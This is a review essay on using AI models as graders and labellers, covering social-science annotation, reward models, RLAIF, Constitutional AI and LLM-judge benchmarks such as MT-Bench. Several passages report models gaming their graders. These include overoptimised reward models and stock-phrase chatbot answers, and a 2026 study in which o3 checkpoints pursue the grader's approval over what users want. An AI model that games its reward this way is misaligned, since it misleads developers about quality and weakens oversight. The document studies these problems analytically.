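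By 2025, workers on Mechanical Turk appeared to use language models far more than those on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed about 50 people on each platform about drones and privacy, and checked their answers for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected that under 10 percent of respondents on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. When they simply asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of them. They could not be certain who had used a model, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

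Many researchers have noticed the same thing in their own data. Of the 100 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. Six of those 44 had kept some such answers in their data without marking them. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to help fill in the survey itself.)

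Other evidence is more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found little sign so far of chatbots completing surveys, although it flagged around 16 percent of 400 responses from one survey company. Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, funded the study and supplied the detector. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman argues that careless people cause most of the bad data. He draws on studies from 2018 to 2023, mostly before chatbots were common.

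Nearly all of this research concerns written answers. Choosing a label takes one click, so a worker has less reason to consult a chatbot, and a worker who does leaves no text for a detector to examine. The crowd workers in the Zurich study probably didn't use ChatGPT much. If they had, two of them would have agreed far more often than 56 percent of the time.

Even the suspicion that crowd workers use language models weakens the case for hiring them. As Veselovsky and colleagues pointed out in their first paper, a researcher who will get a model's answers anyway can get them more cheaply from the model. The suspicion also weakens validation studies. If crowd workers take their labels from a language model, high agreement between the crowd and an LLM judge shows only that two models agree.

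*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule out that crowd workers used a model. It compares models' labels for harmful election posts with those of 34 Mechanical Turk workers, recruited in September 2025, just after Xu and Malkin's survey. The workers needed Master status, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent. Nothing indicates that these workers used a model. But Xu and Malkin got their result despite requiring an approval rate above 98 percent, so a good record on the platform is weak protection against model use.

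Carelessness also makes crowd work more expensive than it looks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students had done the same work in a pilot for $68.75, and more accurately than crowd workers who called themselves experts in English. For a team in that position, the better human alternative to a model is a few people it can train and supervise. People like these also provided the ground truth in Zurich.

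### Mixed replications

Later tests on other texts gave less consistent results. *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tweets from US news organisations were political and whether they mentioned an "exemplar", a term in communication research for a person who appears in a news story to illustrate it or comment on it. Three research assistants labelled 1,000 tweets for each yes-or-no question, and an expert settled their disagreements, so the difficult tweets stayed in the test.

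GPT-4 did well on political content, but with a generic prompt and no examples, it found only about one in ten of the tweets that contained an exemplar. The human annotators had agreed with each other almost equally well on both questions, so their agreement did not indicate that the model would do much worse on exemplars. DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the human labels, performed best on both questions, matched only by GPT-4 on political content. Training it took hundreds of human labels, an expense that most users of ChatGPT hope to avoid.

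These models are now old, and a newer one would probably do better on exemplars. But the study still shows that success on one labelling task is poor evidence of success on another, even when both use tweets and look simple to people.

### How labelling choices change conclusions

Social scientists usually use labels to answer a broader question, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A model that labels most sentences correctly can still give the wrong answer if it makes more mistakes on one party's manifestos.

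Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published research, including the Zurich tweets, and had 18 models label the texts using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one on whether the difference was statistically significant, or on its direction.

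| Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B (a very small model) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found the opposite difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and one for those where they did. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, at 31 percent. Most of its advantage over the very small model came from missing fewer real differences, and it reported false differences just as often as that model did.

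Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one of the Zurich relevance tasks, some labels with an F1 score of 96 out of 100 led to wrong conclusions 16 percent of the time. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by trying several combinations of model and prompt and reporting only the one that gave the desired result. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. For 68 percent of the hypotheses where human labels did show a difference, some combination reversed it. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference for about 70 percent of the hypotheses that had none. A reader who sees only the published prompt can't tell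 whether the researcher tried others.

Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers that tested labelling with language models or gave advice on it. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did not mention validating the model.

Models aren't responsible for the whole 31 percent figure. Baumann and colleagues followed the Zurich study in removing texts on which annotators disagreed, then treated the remaining human labels as free of error, but a second team of people would also have changed some of the conclusions, especially the borderline ones. As a remedy, the study tried using just 100 human labels and no model labels. This cut false differences to around 10 percent, but a sample that small detects few differences of any kind, real or false. Even random labels had a low rate of false differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk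 was still about 20 percent. Statistical methods can combine human and model labels, but they also miss more real effects.

### Disagreement on the same texts

Newer models have made it harder to say that the human label is the right one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies to 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students, all with the same codebooks. The students didn't discuss difficult cases, so they had no information that the models lacked. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the students much less often.

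The models also tended to disagree with each other on the texts that divided the students. Rewriting a vague codebook brought both people and models closer to agreement. Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules. They argue that researchers shouldn't automatically count a model as wrong when it differs from a person, and suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review.

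This is stronger evidence for models than the Zurich study, because it compares them with attentive people and keeps the disputed texts. But the three students were the paper's own authors, and they wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. They addressed the second problem by repeating the analysis on three studies with original, more detailed codebooks, and the main findings held.

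However, equal agreement rates don't settle the problem that Baumann and colleagues raised. Suppose a model and a student each differ from a second student on 15 of 100 manifesto sentences. If the first student's differences follow no pattern, but the model's all make Conservative sentences look more right-wing, only the model's labels will exaggerate the gap between the parties. Comparing several models won't reveal this error if they all make it.

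## Alignment research: from human feedback to AI feedback

Social scientists adopted AI graders mainly to save money. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, adopted them both to save money and because they expected models to become so capable that people could no longer check the models' work. They also used the graders to train other models, which was riskier.

### The reward model

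In reinforcement learning, a system practises a task, gets a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. This works well in video games, where a program can compute the reward, but it isn't clear how to write a program that scores a robot's attempt to scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted people to judge the behaviour instead (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Nobody could watch the thousands of hours of practice that such systems need, so the researchers trained a second model to predict people's judgements.

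A person watches two video clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The researchers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every clip a score. The scores have to fit the person's choices through this formula:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and P is the predicted chance that the person picks A. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives it 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings use the same idea, with games in place of comparisons. The system then practises with the reward model's score as its reward, while people keep comparing new clips and the reward model keeps learning from their choices.

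People judged less than one percent of the system's behaviour. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. For an Atari game, they estimated that five hours of human labour cost about $36 and the computing about $25, so human feedback was already affordable.

A reward model is an AI grader, because it scores all the behaviour that no person looked at. Christiano and colleagues also tested a reward model trained only on comparisons of clips from early in training. The system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only some of what the game's score measured, and human error played no part, because the labels in this test came from the real score.

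Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language at OpenAI. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, and a language model then learned to write summaries that scored well. Its full reward had two parts:

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The first part is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The second is a penalty that grows as the model becomes more likely to write y than it was before this training. Here π is the probability of y now, π₀ is its probability before this training, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the model's summaries close to the kinds that the reward model was trained on.

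In 61 percent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The reward model substituted for hired labellers, who substituted for the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, then hired labellers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5 percent of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9 percent), which made it as good as a person by the usual standard of a validation study.

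The reward model still had a bias towards length. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, and the reward model only 62.6 percent. Training makes a bias like this more harmful, because the model being trained can exploit it. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models to different degrees against an earlier version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

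### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this decline precisely takes a very large number of human labels, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how its score from the gold model changed.

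They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constant α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. In an invented best-of-n example where α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain reaches 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, drops to 0.8 at a distance of 4 and falls to zero at 5.

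Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a developer could optimise against them for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped no more than stopping training early.

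Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. A model optimised against it will then keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

This experiment openly treats an AI grader as ground truth, and for a good reason. It measures how quickly a copy stops being a reliable guide to the original, and a model can serve as the original. The result plausibly holds for human graders too, because Stiennon and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with human labellers.

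But the experiment can't measure how far the gold model itself departs from human judgment, because an answer that fools the gold model counts as a good answer. Gao and colleagues name a version of this as their main limitation, since even human labels may not match what people actually want. The effect may also differ in size with human judges. Unlike people, the gold model is always consistent, and it shares an architecture with the proxies, so they may make the same mistakes, which would hide some of the damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but gave no explicit law for its effect, although a developer who pays for labels has to decide how many to buy.

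### A judge that disappeared

Alignment researchers also built graders to test models rather than to train them. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that invite a popular falsehood, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers marked all the answers behind their main results themselves, but this was too expensive to expect of everyone who might use the benchmark, so they also made a grader called GPT-judge.

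Lin and colleagues made GPT-judge by fine-tuning (further training) a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on about 22,400 examples. Each consisted of a question, an answer and the label "true" or "false". The researchers wrote about 6,900 of the answers as reference answers. Models generated the other 15,500, which the researchers judged themselves. To validate the method, they left out one family of models at a time, trained on the others, and compared the grader's verdicts on the omitted family's answers with their own.

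TruthfulQA reported that GPT-judge was 90 to 96 percent accurate, which matches its results on the largest model in each family. Across all 19 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy ranged from 80 to 96 percent, and nine fell below 90. The largest GPT-3 model gave so many false answers that a grader that marked everything false would have been right 80 percent of the time. On a human participant's answers, GPT-judge was 89.5 percent accurate, below the 94 percent it would have scored by marking everything true.

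The figure for human answers matters more now because models have become much more truthful since 2021. GPT-judge also had trouble with longer answers, which chatbots tend to write. It marked as false an answer that joked about the Loch Ness Monster before correctly naming the Atlantic salmon as the largest animal in the loch. Lin and colleagues listed this kind of mistake and said that human evaluation should remain the gold standard. They intended GPT-judge only for their own 817 questions, and there it ranked the models within each family in the same order as the researchers did.

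By February 2024, OpenAI had taken down Curie, the commercial model that GPT-judge ran on, so nobody could use GPT-judge to score new models the same way as the old ones. Other developers trained replacements on open models, including *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, which uses Meta's Llama 2, and one from a developer called 3244we that uses Llama 3. A difference between two published TruthfulQA scores may therefore come from the judges instead of the models.

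*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* offers a version of the benchmark that needs no judge, because the model picks between one correct and one incorrect answer. This makes scores repeatable, but the benchmark no longer tests what a model writes without seeing the options.

Researchers can still lose access to the models they use as judges. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often prefer fine-tuned judges to prompting a leading model, because the fine-tuned judges perform better at a smaller size. OpenAI runs customers' fine-tuned models only until it retires the underlying models. A team that fine-tunes an open model can at least keep a copy.

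### Constitutional AI

Reward models and GPT-judge learned from human verdicts. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed those verdicts from the part of training that teaches a chatbot to be harmless. They replaced tens of thousands of human labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They wrote the principles themselves, in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way, and said that a wider group should write them in future.

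The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers ask a chatbot trained only to be helpful for something harmful, such as help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it complies. They then have it criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. In this case, the new answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeat the criticism and revision several times with principles drawn at random, then train a new model on the revised answers.

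The second stage follows the reward-model recipe, with a model in place of the labellers. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" reads both, along with a principle, and picks one. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record the probability that the feedback model gives each option, so the labels reflect how close each choice was. They train a reward model on these labels and then train the chatbot against it.

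The method still relied heavily on people. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons made by AI for harmlessness and 135,296 made by people for helpfulness. The chatbot that wrote the criticisms had learned from human feedback, and people had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Crowd workers also judged the finished models.

Before training, Bai and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise the better of two answers, using 438 comparisons they had written and ranked. The largest models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. Crowd workers later rated chatbots trained on AI feedback as more harmless than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback.

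A change in workers' instructions complicated the comparison between human labels and AI labels. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project, in which workers had often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". In the new tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were harmless. The chatbot trained on human feedback had learned from the earlier labels, so it lost points under the new instructions. The experiment shows that a team can change its aims quickly by using principles and AI labels, but not that AI labels beat human labels collected with the same aims.

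The chatbots also learned to exploit their grader. After too much training, their answers to harmful prompts became overly harsh or included stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one chatbot rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading examples.

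### Simulated annotators and cheaper labels

Bai and colleagues hadn't directly compared human and AI labels for the same task. Two groups did so in 2023.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to imitate human feedback cheaply for research at universities. The Stanford-led team created 13 simulated annotators by varying the prompts and the OpenAI models. For training data, they also reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random to mimic the inconsistency of human annotators. A thousand labels cost $6, compared with $300 for crowd workers. For evaluation, they used the same 13 annotators without the reversals, and this method led to the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

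The simulated annotators used for evaluation agreed with the majority vote of three crowd workers 65 percent of the time, and a fourth worker agreed with it 66 percent of the time. Both figures are low for a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 50 percent. Agreement was much better at the system level. Across 11 systems, the ranking from simulated feedback and evaluation correlated with the human ranking at 0.98, or 0.94 when only the systems the team had trained were included.

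A simpler design, with a single GPT-4 prompt, matched people about as well as the group of 13 did and was far more consistent. But when that prompt supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, more optimisation always seemed to help, whereas quality peaked and then fell when people supplied both. A researcher who relied on the prompt would have trained for too long without realising it.

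Dubois and colleagues then asked people to judge the answers of models trained on each kind of label against those of an OpenAI model.

| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with reversals | 43% |

Training on the simulated annotators' labels raised the win rate from 37 to 47 percent when the same annotators did the judging, but people saw no improvement. Although Dubois and colleagues say they designed the noisy labels for comparing training methods, not for making good models, the result clearly shows that a grader's scores can rise without any improvement that people can detect.

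In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To argue that models could supply the labels, they cited the Zurich study of ChatGPT and crowd workers, although it had tested the labelling of tweets and news articles, not preferences between answers. They used Google's PaLM 2 Large to label pairs of answers for training much smaller models. They asked it for a preference on each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. Human evaluators then judged the answers the trained models produced.

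| Task and measure | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, but AI feedback's advantage on the third was. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

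The labeller's agreement with people was less impressive than these results, at 78 percent on summaries and around 70 percent on dialogue. Lee and colleagues compare the 78 percent with the 73 to 77 percent agreement between people that Stiennon and colleagues reported. The comparison favours the model because Lee's group kept only the pairs on which a human annotator was highly confident, and those are easier to judge.

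Labels from a much weaker model worked almost as well for training. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of summary pairs, yet the model trained on its labels beat the starting model 68 percent of the time, not significantly below the 71 percent for the large labeller. This is probably because many of the small labeller's mistakes were random, and a reward model trained on thousands of labels can average those out. Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and had the small labeller score summaries from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60 percent of the time.

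AI feedback soon had other uses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the tools developers had built to get cheap preference labels also came to be used for evaluation, and later for training with rubrics as rewards.

### The argument for scalable oversight

Saving money was one argument for AI feedback. Another was that it could help with "scaling supervision", as Bai and colleagues called what is now better known as scalable oversight. They argue that AI systems already match or beat people at some tasks and will do so at more. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't supply useful labels, but another capable model might be able to, or might help the person do so. Stiennon and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020 and suggested training models to help people evaluate outputs.

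Bai and colleagues attach two conditions to AI supervision. The supervisor has to keep up with the ability of the model it supervises and stay aligned with what people intend. They also warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions get made.

Critics doubt that anyone can guarantee the second condition, because AI feedback passes the labelling model's errors on to the new model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review subtitled *A Statistical Perspective*, treats the switch to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that a model does. If the model's preferences are biased or overconfident, so is the training objective. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. Collecting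 more labels reduces noise but not bias. Lee and colleagues accept the point in their own paper and say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

Human feedback is more biased than the term "low-bias" suggests. Anthropic's crowd workers taught its earlier chatbots to be evasive, and the crowd workers for AlpacaFarm favoured longer answers. Anyone can read a written principle and object to it, which isn't possible with the combined effect of 100,000 labels. But readers still can't see how the feedback model interprets the principle, so a bias in that interpretation could do harm without being noticed.

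The evidence for combining human and AI labels is mixed. The 2025 paper describes a hybrid method, developed after researchers found that AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. Lee and colleagues combined the two kinds of label and got no improvement over human labels alone.

The experiments also support only part of the argument for scalable oversight. Bai, Dubois, Lee and their colleagues could all ask crowd workers which answers were better, because the tasks were ordinary conversations, instructions and summaries. They showed that AI feedback can work where people can check it. If people can't judge the answers, comparing the grader's verdicts with theirs is of little use, and a team has to rely on problems with known solutions or trust that the grader's skill carries over from tasks people can judge.

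### Learning to please the grader

Suppose a grader rewards exactly what users want. A model trained against it may learn to serve the users or to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way until the grader and the users disagree, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such a disagreement in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* explains the method with a programming example. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using them. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users like them too. To tell these apart, the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents that presented as fact that the grader rewards one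 thing and that the users or developers want another. The test itself then didn't have to mention either belief.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a single training run. The later versions sided with the grader more often. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often a released model would do this. It does suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval even when it believes people want something else.

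## Chatbot evaluation: Vicuna, MT-Bench and the 80 percent agreement result

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later, a team of students and professors from Berkeley and other universities used it to grade Vicuna, a chatbot they had built, and warned readers not to take the grades too seriously. By June the same team had compared GPT-4 with human raters in Zheng et al., the study that introduced MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with people over 80 percent of the time, and this result became a standard reason for using an LLM judge. However, the figure excludes about a third of the votes, and agreement was lowest when the chatbots being compared were similar in quality, which is when developers most need a judge.

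### The Vicuna post

LMSYS introduced its chatbot, Vicuna, in a 2023 blog post. The team made it by fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Training cost around $300. LMSYS claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the post's title and, in a note beside the asterisk, attributed the figure to "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4".

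GPT-4 wrote the 80 questions used to evaluate Vicuna, in categories such as roleplay, coding and rough estimation. It then compared Vicuna's answer to each question with another chatbot's and scored both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna earned 638 points, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693.

A ratio like this makes weak chatbots look good, because GPT-4 gave even poor answers a fair number of points. Alpaca, an earlier chatbot from Stanford, earned 583 points to Vicuna's 704. That gives it 83 percent of Vicuna's quality, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90 percent of the questions. Vicuna's total also varied with its opponent, ranging from 638 when graded beside ChatGPT to 704 beside Alpaca. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45 percent of the questions, a figure in the post that is easier to interpret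 than the ratio.

LMSYS also wrote that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and maths, and that the method was not yet rigorous. Some early readers made clear that GPT-4 was the judge. The Decoder's news story on Vicuna had the accurate headline "GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT".

Other developers soon published percentages of their own. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to fine-tune large models using less memory, reported that its Guanaco chatbot reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions. Microsoft's *Orca* (2023) reported 95 percent of ChatGPT's quality across three sets of prompts. Both papers named GPT-4 as the judge and reported that it favoured whichever answer came first. A smaller Guanaco got 87.3 percent of ChatGPT's score with the answers in one order and 93.4 percent in the other. The QLoRA team also collected human ratings and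 concluded that GPT-4 was a "somewhat reliable alternative" to them.

### A second look at the same questions

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured the order effect on the original 80 questions. GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's twice, once in each order, and its verdict changed on 37 of the 80. Vicuna won 51 percent of the questions when its answer came first and 24 percent when it came second, even though the prompt had told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the much weaker Alpaca, only four verdicts changed.

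Three of the researchers then judged the 80 pairs themselves. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 52.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.24). On average, each researcher matched the majority 71.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.54), but that figure is inflated because their own votes counted towards it.

Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's agreement with the human majority to 62.5 percent by having it explain before scoring, repeating each judgment, and averaging over both orders of the answers. They raised it to 73.8 percent by having people judge the fifth of the questions on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most. Part of this gain is automatic, because on those questions the human majority supplied both the verdict and the ground truth.

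### Other graders of early 2023

Three other teams were testing prompted models as graders around the same time, mostly on stories, summaries and short dialogues. All three compared the models' grades with human ratings.

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave language models the same instructions as human raters. Three English teachers and several models rated 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the writing prompt. The teachers rated the human stories higher on all four qualities, as did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Two weaker models showed no clear preference.

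This agreement was at the system level, with only two groups of stories to rank. On single stories, Chiang and Lee compared text-davinci-003 with the teachers using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two raters put pairs of items in the same order. It ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. If no ratings are tied, a tau of 0.12 means that the raters order 56 percent of pairs the same way. The model's ratings also differed much less between the two groups. On enjoyment, the teachers rated the human stories 1.19 points higher than GPT-2's, and text-davinci-003 rated them 0.15 points higher.

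A teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, and the model cost under $5. Chiang and Lee wrote that their aim was "not to replace human evaluation". They recommended using models for quick checks during development and people for a final check before release.

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, obtained scores without asking the model for a verdict. They gave it an instruction, such as to write a fluent and grammatical summary of an article, and calculated how likely it was to produce the summary they wanted to grade:

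GPTScore = Σ wₜ log p(hₜ | earlier words, instruction, article)

Here hₜ is the word at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and the weights wₜ are all equal. A summary made of words the model expects gets a high score. Fu and colleagues tested 19 models on 37 datasets covering 22 qualities, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. For the fluency of translations, the average correlation with human ratings was only 0.11, or 0.16 when the prompt included examples. For whole dialogues, one version of GPT-3 averaged 0.54, while a later version of the same size, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, averaged 0.14.

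The best-known of the three methods is Microsoft's. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a definition of a quality such as coherence, had it write its own list of evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave whole numbers, which produced many ties, so the researchers averaged the possible scores according to their probability:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

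If GPT-4 has a 60 percent chance of giving a summary a 3 and a 40 percent chance of giving it a 4, the summary scores 3.4. OpenAI didn't reveal the model's probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking GPT-4 for each score 20 times.

On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, G-Eval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for UniEval, a much smaller trained grader, and 0.417 for GPTScore. Most of G-Eval's lead came from using GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, its correlation fell to 0.401, below both rivals, while removing the written evaluation steps but keeping GPT-4 lowered it only to 0.500.

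Liu and colleagues also found that G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's summaries above those of freelance writers even where human judges had preferred the writers' versions. They warned that training a model on such scores might reinforce its existing tendencies. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists G-Eval, with 822 citations, and describes it as closer to human judgment than BLEU or ROUGE, a similar word-matching score for summaries. It is closer, but with a correlation of about 0.5, it still often disagrees with human judges about individual summaries.

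### Chatbot Arena as a human standard

None of these studies had votes from ordinary chatbot users. LMSYS began collecting them in April 2023, when it opened a public website called *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one before seeing their names. LMSYS turns the votes into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. Elo uses the same formula as reward models, scaled so that a chatbot with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time.

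After a week the site had 4,700 votes, and by 19 June it had 42,000, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*. Vicuna was then rated 1061, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, 1130, and Alpaca 930. At those ratings, visitors should prefer Vicuna to GPT-3.5 about 40 percent of the time and to Alpaca about 68 percent of the time. GPT-4 had preferred Vicuna to Alpaca much more often, though on different questions.

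Arena voters ask their own questions, unlike most paid annotators. But they are anonymous volunteers who don't have to check whether an answer is true. Their votes are therefore a good measure of what visitors like, but not of accuracy. LMSYS, which ran the Arena, also entered its own chatbot.

### How the MT-Bench study worked

Zheng and colleagues, the LMSYS team again, wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories, and gave each question a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The six chatbots in the study were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

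The paper calls its 58 human raters "expert-level" because most were graduate students. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions and cast about 3,000 votes in total. For a second comparison, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena.

They also tested the judges for biases. To test for order bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and had the judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65 percent of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46 percent and Claude-v1 on 24 percent. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the first answer. The test was deliberately hard, because two answers from one chatbot can be almost equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the far weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8 percent of the time.

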